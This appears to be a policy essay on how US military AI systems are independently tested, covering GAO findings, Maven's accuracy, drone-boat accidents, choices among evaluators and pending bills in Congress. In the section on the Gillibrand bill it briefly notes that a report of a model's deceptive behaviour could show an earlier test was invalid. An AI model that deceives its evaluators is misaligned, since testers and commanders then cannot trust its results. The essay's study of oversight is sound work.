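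By February 2026 the AI office's Responsible AI division, whose duties include testing and monitoring, had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the reorganisation. The working group that coordinates this work across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials at four organisations told GAO that collaboration could have eased problems they had during the break. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI remained unfinished.

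The AI office said the working group had stopped meeting because of other priorities, including a set of tools for generative AI. That is reasonable, since such tools could help more projects than another meeting would. But the group still has no charter setting members' roles or a meeting schedule, so it could easily lapse again. GAO recommended writing a charter and addressing the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both, but GAO still listed them as open later that month.

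### Results for individual systems

Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program, began in 2017. It finds objects in images and video so that analysts can look at them in nearly real time. In February 2024 Bloomberg published accuracy figures from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had used Maven in its exercises. The corps' soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

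The result in snow is close to what one would expect from the drone example. But the figures are out of date, because the software has since changed. They also came from a unit that used Maven, which is better than getting them from the contractor but is not an independent test. Even the old version could have been useful at 60 percent. Analysts can't watch every video, so a program that directs them to likely tanks may help them find more in total, provided they check what it reports. A good operational test would compare analysts with Maven to analysts without it.

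American forces used Maven in the 2026 campaign against Iran, which shows that commanders were willing to rely on it in a large war. They may have learned a great deal about its strengths, but its use there does not give outsiders an error rate. Nobody normally goes back to examine every vehicle the software did not flag, and a successful strike does not reveal whether Maven, an analyst or another source found the target. No independent test result for the version used against Iran appears to be public.

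The Navy's drone boats had more visible problems. During a Navy trial off California in July 2025, a software fault left one boat drifting, and another ran into it and jumped over its deck, Reuters reported that August. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea had built the boats. In a trial a few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters' sources blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other suppliers.

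Problems are to be expected in early trials, and it is much better for boats to collide off California than in a war. The faults are still informative because they arose where different companies' products connected, and each company could have tested its own part without finding them. The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, so the trials affected a decision. But they were not an independent operational test, and two accidents are too few to show much about how often the boats fail. By contrast, the test office had published an availability rate for the minesweeping gear on the Littoral Combat Ship's drone boat.

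The Army found security faults in a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, its new command network, which is meant to bring battlefield data and AI tools together for commanders. Anduril led the prototype, with Palantir and Microsoft among its partners. According to Reuters, a September 2025 memo by the Army's chief technology officer rated it "very high risk". The Army could not control which users saw which data, track what they did, or confirm that the software was secure. One application had 25 serious weaknesses in its code.

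These ordinary security faults would be dangerous even if the network contained no AI. An enemy who got into it might need only to change the data that commanders see, rather than devise a clever attack on a recognition model. The memo also came from inside the service that wanted the network, which is a good sign because it means an official with the right expertise was willing to put bad news in writing early.

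When the memo became public that October, the Army said it had already dealt with the problems, and Anduril said the findings no longer reflected the state of the prototype. Both may be right, since software is much easier to repair than a tank. Early testing is also meant to find such faults before soldiers depend on the network. But these assurances came from the organisations responsible for the network, and, as with the V-22, only another test could confirm the repairs.

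The test office's annual report for fiscal year 2025 does not establish how well AI performs either. Its totals for effective and suitable systems include systems of every kind, so they can't be used as a pass rate for AI. An aircraft or ship with a small AI component may also fail for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage of spare parts.

Outsiders know least about the commercial language models that the Pentagon now offers to its staff. Evaluations by the models' developers and AISI can reveal dangerous abilities or a tendency to misbehave, but unlike an operational test, they do not measure whether a headquarters makes better decisions with a model than without one.

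## How should independent evaluation of military AI be set up?

No organisation has the expertise, access and independence to evaluate military AI alone, so several have to share the work. AI specialists could examine the model, a service test agency could try it with troops, and the test office could approve the plan and report the conclusions. Who chooses and pays the evaluators matters at least as much as how they divide the work, because a tester who needs another contract from the program office has a reason to judge that office's system leniently.

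### Eight possible evaluators

One candidate, a federally funded research centre such as IDA, is a nonprofit that works for a government sponsor under a long-term agreement. Another, a civilian AI institute such as Britain's AISI or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce, tests advanced models for the government but does not buy or use weapons.

| Evaluator | Expertise | Access | Who appoints and pays it | What bad news could cost it |
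|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model and its training | Everything about the model, little about combat | Its own managers, from sales or the contract | Later sales |
| Program office | The contract and the whole system | Whatever the contract provides | The service, from the program's budget | Funding, schedule and promotions |
| Using command | The mission and its own troops | The system in daily use, seldom the model itself | The service or the Secretary, from operating funds | A system it asked for or relies on |
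| Service test agency | Trials with ordinary troops | Ranges and troops, but no general right to program records | The service chief, with the program paying for the test | The chief's goodwill |
| Test office | Test design and independent analysis | Pentagon records, but not necessarily the vendor's | The president and Senate choose the director, and Congress provides the money | Staff, contracts and influence |
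| Federally funded research centre | Statistics, engineering and classified work | What its sponsor gives it | Its government sponsor | The sponsor's next task |
| Commercial firm | Often the newest AI test methods | What the customer and the vendor allow | Whoever hires it | Other business with the same customer |
| Civilian AI institute | Advanced general-purpose models | Often voluntary access from developers, few military data | A civilian department | Developers' cooperation and political support |

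The vendor should test its model first and most often, because it can find and repair a fault on the same day, but relying on the vendor's results alone is a problem.

The command that uses a system has mixed incentives. Its soldiers suffer if the reconnaissance drone mistakes cars for tanks, so it has a stronger reason than the program office to want accurate results. The most informative public figures on Maven came from a corps that used it. But a command may have asked for the system or built its plans around it, and one that badly needs drones may accept poor ones. The command's reports are valuable evidence, but it should not be the only judge.

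A research centre has no product to sell, but it depends heavily on its sponsor. Hegseth's 2025 order stopped IDA's work for the test office without citing any problem with IDA's findings. A civilian institute is less exposed to pressure from the Pentagon, but it also has less contact with infantry units and can't judge whether a company fights better with a drone.

Adding evaluators helps only if they would miss different faults. Suppose each of two evaluators has a 30 percent chance of missing a fault in a drone's software. If their misses are independent, both will miss the fault 9 percent of the time. But if both rely on the vendor's images, and the fault appears only in conditions those images don't show, the second evaluator adds almost nothing. Evaluators should therefore have separate data as well as separate sources of funding.

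### Scale AI as tester and supplier

Commercial evaluators can have a financial interest in the kinds of systems they test. In February 2024 Scale AI, which made its name preparing AI training data, announced that the Pentagon's AI office had chosen it to develop ways of testing large language models for military use. Scale also sold Donovan, its own AI software for military and intelligence staff. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, named Scale the lead contractor for Thunderforge, a project that uses AI agents in military planning. That June, Meta, which develops its own language models, bought 49 percent of Scale.

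None of this shows that Scale skewed a result, and its experience with models was a good reason to hire it. But a harsh report could annoy officials who might buy Scale's other products, or could help Scale if the model belonged to a rival, so Scale could be biased for or against a model.

The conflict-of-interest rule in section 4171 would not necessarily cover this, because a firm can have no connection with the system under test and still compete with its vendor. The rule also applies only to the test office's advisers, and the AI office, not the test office, hired Scale.

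Banning every firm with defense business from testing military AI would leave too few evaluators, since few other firms employ people with both AI expertise and security clearances. A narrower rule could bar a firm from testing the kind of product it sells, require it to disclose its business with the vendor and the vendor's rivals, and keep it from bidding for work on a system for two years after testing it.

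### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an evaluator comes from outside defense. The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment on this system with 473 factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

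Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, when the true share was 59 percent. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

The researchers changed how auditing worked for about half of the factories, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent technical staff repeat some of the measurements as "back-checks". In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

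Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from choosing better auditors. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between factories, but the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

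The parts of this package probably reinforce one another. Suppose a flattering report would bring an evaluator $2 million in later work. If a second team repeats one job in five and would notice the exaggeration half of the time, it has a 10 percent chance of catching it. The penalty would then have to exceed $20 million to make exaggeration unprofitable. If random assignment cuts the value of a flattering report to $200,000, a penalty of just over $2 million is enough. Back-checks may therefore need implausibly large penalties unless they are combined with random assignment, but they are still needed because random assignment does nothing about a lazy evaluator.

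The Pentagon could copy much of this. For the reconnaissance drone, the test office could pick an evaluator at random from a qualified list, pay it from a central fund, and have another team repeat a random tenth of the work. Rerunning the software on stored pictures costs little, so these checks would be cheaper for AI than for missiles.

The comparison has limits, however. Gujarat's regulator did not own the factories, whereas the Pentagon buys, uses and tests its own weapons, so a central fund would free evaluators from the program office but not from the Secretary. A verdict on the drone also depends on judgement about what the infantry company needed, unlike a smoke reading, which is a single number. Gujarat had plenty of auditors to choose from, but a secret program might have only one or two qualified evaluators. The researchers also changed several things together, so we do not know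 how much of the improvement the Pentagon would get from copying only one of them.

### Access to the model and control of the test

Even an honest evaluator can reach the wrong verdict if it has too little access to the system. The Air Force has already had trouble getting enough access to companies' proprietary models. Each contract should give testers the model or a secure way to query it, the training data, records from the model's use, and notice of every update. The program office has to negotiate these terms while companies are still competing for the work.

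A vendor may reasonably fear that its trade secrets will leak, especially to a commercial evaluator that sells a similar product. Instead of handing over the model, the vendor could let the testers work on the vendor's secured computers. The testers would then need a way to use their hidden test pictures without letting the vendor keep copies. They would also need their own copy of the results, so that they wouldn't lose access when a contract ended, as happened in 2025.

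According to a summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee, the Senate's defense bill for 2027 would require contractors to justify restrictions on technical data, instead of requiring the government to show that it needs the data. That could strengthen the testers' position, although training images and a model's parameters may not count as technical data.

The evaluator should also choose the scenarios. In the Bradley tests, the Army avoided shots that might hit the vehicle's stored ammunition, and in the early Aegis tests, crews could predict where attacks would come from. For the drone, an independent tester could choose the season, the enemy's camouflage and the mix of vehicles on the road, and tell the program office only what it needs to know to prepare safely.

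Independent testers can also choose poor test conditions. The Army complained, fairly, that the Sergeant York's testers let enemy helicopters hover beyond the gun's range. A program office should be able to object in writing before the test. If the two sides still disagree, the testers can run the test both ways and report the results separately, so that officials can see whether the weapon fails in both or only under the disputed conditions.

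### When a test should hold back a system

The rule that full-rate production must wait for the test office's report works better for missiles than for AI models. Once a vendor has trained the drone's software, the Army can copy it to every drone in an afternoon, so there is no production run to delay. For AI, a better rule would limit how many units may use the system, and for which missions, until the evaluator has reported.

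Giving the test office a veto would go too far, because testers already have reason to be too cautious and the director would probably use it too often. Congress could instead put wider use of a system on hold until the office reports, set a deadline for the report, and let the hold lapse if the office misses the deadline through its own fault. This would also address the complaint about slow approvals, because testers, too, would have a reason to avoid delay.

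Sometimes the Pentagon will have good reason to field a system before a test is finished or a known fault is fixed. One senior official should then sign a waiver that names the fault or the missing test, explains why troops need the system anyway, and expires on a fixed date. Congress should receive a copy. The Navy sent two mine-clearing systems to the fleet without an initial operational test, and an outsider would struggle to say who accepted that risk or why. Having to sign would give an official a personal reason to read the test report first, though it would not make the decision right.

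### A limited release for urgent needs

The strongest objection to independent testing is that soldiers may die while they wait for it to finish. The answer is to let a small number of troops use the system while testing continues. The early use of the Predator in Afghanistan came close to this.

Suppose a division at war needs the drone's new software. After a two-week trial, the Army could release it for 90 days to units with 200 drones in total. Soldiers would have to confirm each alert before anyone fired, the drones would record every flight, and the testers would tell the units what they had not yet checked. If each drone flies twice a day, that makes 36,000 flights. Suppose also that a hidden fault causes a serious incident once in every 5,000 flights.

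| | Limited release | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 200 | 20,000 |
| Flights in 90 days | 36,000 | 3,600,000 |
| Expected serious incidents | About 7 | 720 |

Seven incidents are enough for the Army to notice the fault and few enough to limit the harm, though they may be terrible for the people involved. Commanders would probably stop using the software before the 90 days were over in either case, but the whole fleet would have had seven incidents within the first day.

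A temporary release could become permanent while the remaining tests drag on, as they did with missile defense. The release should therefore expire automatically unless the testers have reported or the official signs a new waiver. A limited release is also less suitable for systems used in decisions to fire, because commanders can't undo a shot by recalling a drone's software.

### What should trigger another test

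Retesting everything after each update would take too much of the testers' time. If a vendor updates a drone's software 12 times a year and each live test takes two weeks, testing takes 168 days a year. The testers could instead spend a day comparing each update with the old version on stored recordings, and hold live tests only after the two updates that change the results most. That would take 40 days a year.

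The testers should set the threshold before they see an update, because a program office in a hurry will be tempted to call every change minor. Some changes should trigger live trials whatever the recordings show. These include a new mission, a new climate, an enemy tactic that has started to work, and any change that lets the system do something that used to need a person's approval. A change in how people use a system can matter as much as new software, as it did when Patriot's crews began to rely on automatic fire.

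### Secrecy and incident reports

The Pentagon has good reason to keep some test results secret. An enemy who learned that the drone failed on tanks in long shadows would park its tanks in long shadows. But the Pentagon could still publish who, if anyone, tested the drone, whether it was effective, suitable and survivable, and whether an official had waived anything. For the most sensitive systems, even a verdict of "not survivable" might help an enemy, so the public version could leave it out.

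Congress needs the full report before a system goes into wide use. Committee staff were still waiting for the F-35 report months after the production decision. A law could require the Pentagon to deliver the report at least 30 days before wide use and to provide a secure place to read it.

Incident reports would show what happens after testing. The drone should log unusual events itself, because tired soldiers will not fill in a form for each false alert, just as F-35 pilots seldom report restarts. The reports should cover near misses, because they are more common than accidents and evaluators can learn many of the same lessons from them.

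A count of incidents is also hard to interpret without the amount of use. Ten incidents in 1,000 flights is five times the rate of 20 in 10,000. If commanders judge units by the raw count, the units that report honestly will look worst, so the reports should go to the testers as well as up the chain of command. People who report problems also need protection, as Colonel Burton's transfer orders suggest.

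### Scarce experts and protected budgets

The Pentagon does not have enough AI specialists to give every program its own. One shared team could serve all the service test agencies and borrow people from research centres and civilian institutes. The agencies would still supply the troops, ranges and knowledge of combat.

The team could also concentrate on the systems that might do the most harm. If one in ten of the Pentagon's 378 known uses of AI could affect a decision to use force (a hypothetical share), about 38 would need the most demanding evaluation. The vendor's tests and an occasional check could be enough for a program that sorts office mail.

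These arrangements will not last if the Secretary can remove the evaluators whenever their findings are inconvenient. Congress could fund the office for several years at a time, give its director a fixed term, and require 60 days' notice before any large cut in staff. It could also set a minimum number of staff, which is simple to enforce but could leave the office with people it does not need. Tying the minimum to the number of programs on the oversight list would be more flexible, but it would give a hostile Secretary another reason to shorten the list. Requiring notice seems the safest of these measures, because it allows a sensible reorganisation and gives Congress time to stop a bad one.

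### The Gillibrand and Schiff bills

Two Democratic U.S. senators introduced bills in June 2026 that would put parts of this into law. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York proposed the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), and Adam Schiff of California proposed the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697).

| | Gillibrand bill | Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "High-consequence" AI, including support for lethal targeting, some cyber operations and autonomous weapons | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or engage targets |
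| Who approves use | One official, at least an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman together, with exceptions |
| Test office's role | None | Approves test plans, sets standards and keeps incident records |
| After a major change | Continuous monitoring, but no stated trigger for a retest | A new review and further testing |
| Reports to Congress | Notice 15 days before a category of AI is first used | Reports twice a year, including on fielded systems that break the rules |
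| Money or staff for the test office | None | None |

Gillibrand's bill covers more kinds of AI. It would probably apply to the reconnaissance drone if soldiers used its alerts to direct artillery. The approving official would have to confirm in writing that realistic developmental and operational testing was complete. This would create personal responsibility, which was missing from several earlier overrides. To allow for urgent needs, the Secretary could notify Congress up to 48 hours after the first use in extraordinary circumstances.

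But the Secretary would choose the approving official, and could choose the under secretary for research and engineering, who is already responsible for speeding up the use of AI. Notice to Congress is required only for the first deployment of a category. If the Pentagon had already notified Congress about target-recognition software, it might not have to do so again for a much worse version.

Gillibrand's bill has more demanding rules on incidents. Companies that supply the most advanced models would have 72 hours to report theft of a model, tampering with its data or a compromised supply chain, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour. The Secretary would then have to pass these reports to listed offices, including the AI office and Cyber Command. The test office is not on the list, although a report of deceptive behaviour by a model could show that an earlier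 test was invalid.

The bill would also ban most autonomous weapons. It would make exceptions for certain defensive systems, such as those that protect ships and bases from incoming attacks, if the Secretary certified them 30 days before fielding. Other autonomous weapons would need a joint resolution of Congress, which would expire after three years. This would give Congress much more control than it has now, but legislators would still depend on the Pentagon's own summary of the tests.

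Schiff's bill does more for independent testing. Its test requirements apply regardless of purchasing route or whether the program is on the oversight list, so a program office could not avoid them by choosing the middle-tier pathway. The tests would have to include realistic civilian activity, which might have helped with Aegis. The bill also permits testers to check whether operators have enough time to reject the machine's recommendation, but after Patriot, it would make more sense to require this check.

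Parts of the bill are awkwardly drafted. It exempts unarmed platforms from its design and review rules but not from its testing rules, so it is unclear whether testers would have to treat the reconnaissance drone as part of a weapon. It would also require the Secretary to stop using any system that could not be shown to comply, but the same paragraph requires a justification for continuing to use it. Congress would need to decide whether the Secretary could keep using such a system with a justification.

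A larger problem is that the bill would give the test office many new duties without any new staff. The office's power to approve test plans is useful only if its staff have time to read them, and another 50 programs would raise its load from about 4.6 programs per post to 5.9.

### A commander who tests what the command buys

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 defense bill by 18 votes to 9 in June 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*. Arms Control Today reports that the section on autonomous weapons largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The section would write the Pentagon's existing review of these weapons into law, require records of how a system selected its targets, and set up a central store of reports on failures and near misses. The Barrier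 Removal Board could then no longer waive the review, as it can while the review is only a policy.

The same section would have the test office ensure that systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", which is close to what Schiff proposed. But the office would struggle to do this if Congress also accepted the administration's proposed budget cut.

By contrast, Section 917 of the bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would allow the president to create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. Its commander would be the "principal operational test and evaluation functional authority" for all programs involving such systems. The commander could write test plans, decide whether a system was effective and suitable, and issue what the bill calls independent reports.

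A joint organisation under the commander would exercise the testing powers and also set requirements for robotic systems. The Secretary could let the commander buy limited quantities for experiments and initial fielding, in contracts of up to $20 million. If the reconnaissance drone cost $5,000, one contract would buy 4,000 of them. The $20 million limit does not apply to equipment that a service has already listed in a catalogue at a fixed price. The commander would also have a separate budget category, whose size would presumably depend on how useful Congress thought robotic systems were.

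The robotics commander could therefore set the drone's requirement, buy it, test it and call it effective. The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel objected to much the same combination of roles in the Army in 1970. The commander might be a better judge than a program manager, because the command would train troops to use the drones. But an adverse finding would reflect badly on the commander's own requirement and purchase.

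The idea has advantages. A Senate staffer told Breaking Defense that warfare was changing so quickly that the Pentagon needed "some measure of centralization". The command could bring together scarce specialists, set up test ranges for drones, and pass one service's lessons to the others. It would also be well suited to the repeated early trials that GAO recommends.

Under the bill, the commander's role also does not limit the test office's oversight of programs on its list. This preserves oversight of the largest programs, but many drones are too cheap to qualify as major programs, and the list has become much shorter. The commander could have final authority over testing for a drone that is not on it. Congress could keep the command and avoid most of the problem by giving that authority to a service test agency or the test office, and by automatically listing any system that can select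 its own targets.

If the president creates the command, the Secretary would have to report to Congress each year on how well it tests. This report would be better than no check, but the Secretary would be evaluating an arrangement that the administration chose.

### What Congress has enacted

Most of these proposals were still bills in early December 2026. The main AI measure already in force is in the 2026 defense act, which became Public Law 119-60 in December 2025. It requires the Pentagon to set up a team to oversee the assessment of AI models and to develop a common assessment framework by June 2027. The framework is to cover performance, testing and security, among other things.

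A common framework could make models from different vendors easier to compare, since each program now chooses its own measures. But it does not settle who chooses the evaluator or what happens when a model fails. Vendors will probably have replaced their models several times before the framework is due.

The same law gave the test office some protection but exempted some new software programs from the initial operational test. The Senate's 2027 bill would revise the rules for that exemption.

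| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| AI assessment framework | Law since December 2025, with the framework due in June 2027 |
| Adequate budget request and outside experts for the test office | Law since December 2025 |
| Test exemption for some software programs | Law since December 2025 |
| Gillibrand bill, S. 4656 | Introduced on 2 June 2026 and sent to committee |
| Schiff bill, S. 4697 | Introduced on 8 June 2026 and sent to committee |
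| Senate defense bill for 2027, S. 4784 | Approved by committee |
| House defense bill for 2027 | Passed by the House in July 2026 |

The House passed its defense bill largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House version has its own provisions on AI and would require updates to the policy on autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

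The Senate's bill had made less progress. The last action BillTrack50 lists is from 23 July, when senators withdrew a motion to begin considering it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a separate spending bill, still refers to it by its Senate number, which suggests that it had not become law by then. The two chambers would have to agree on one text before sending it to the president, so the robotics command, the incident reports and the test office's new duties could still be changed or dropped.
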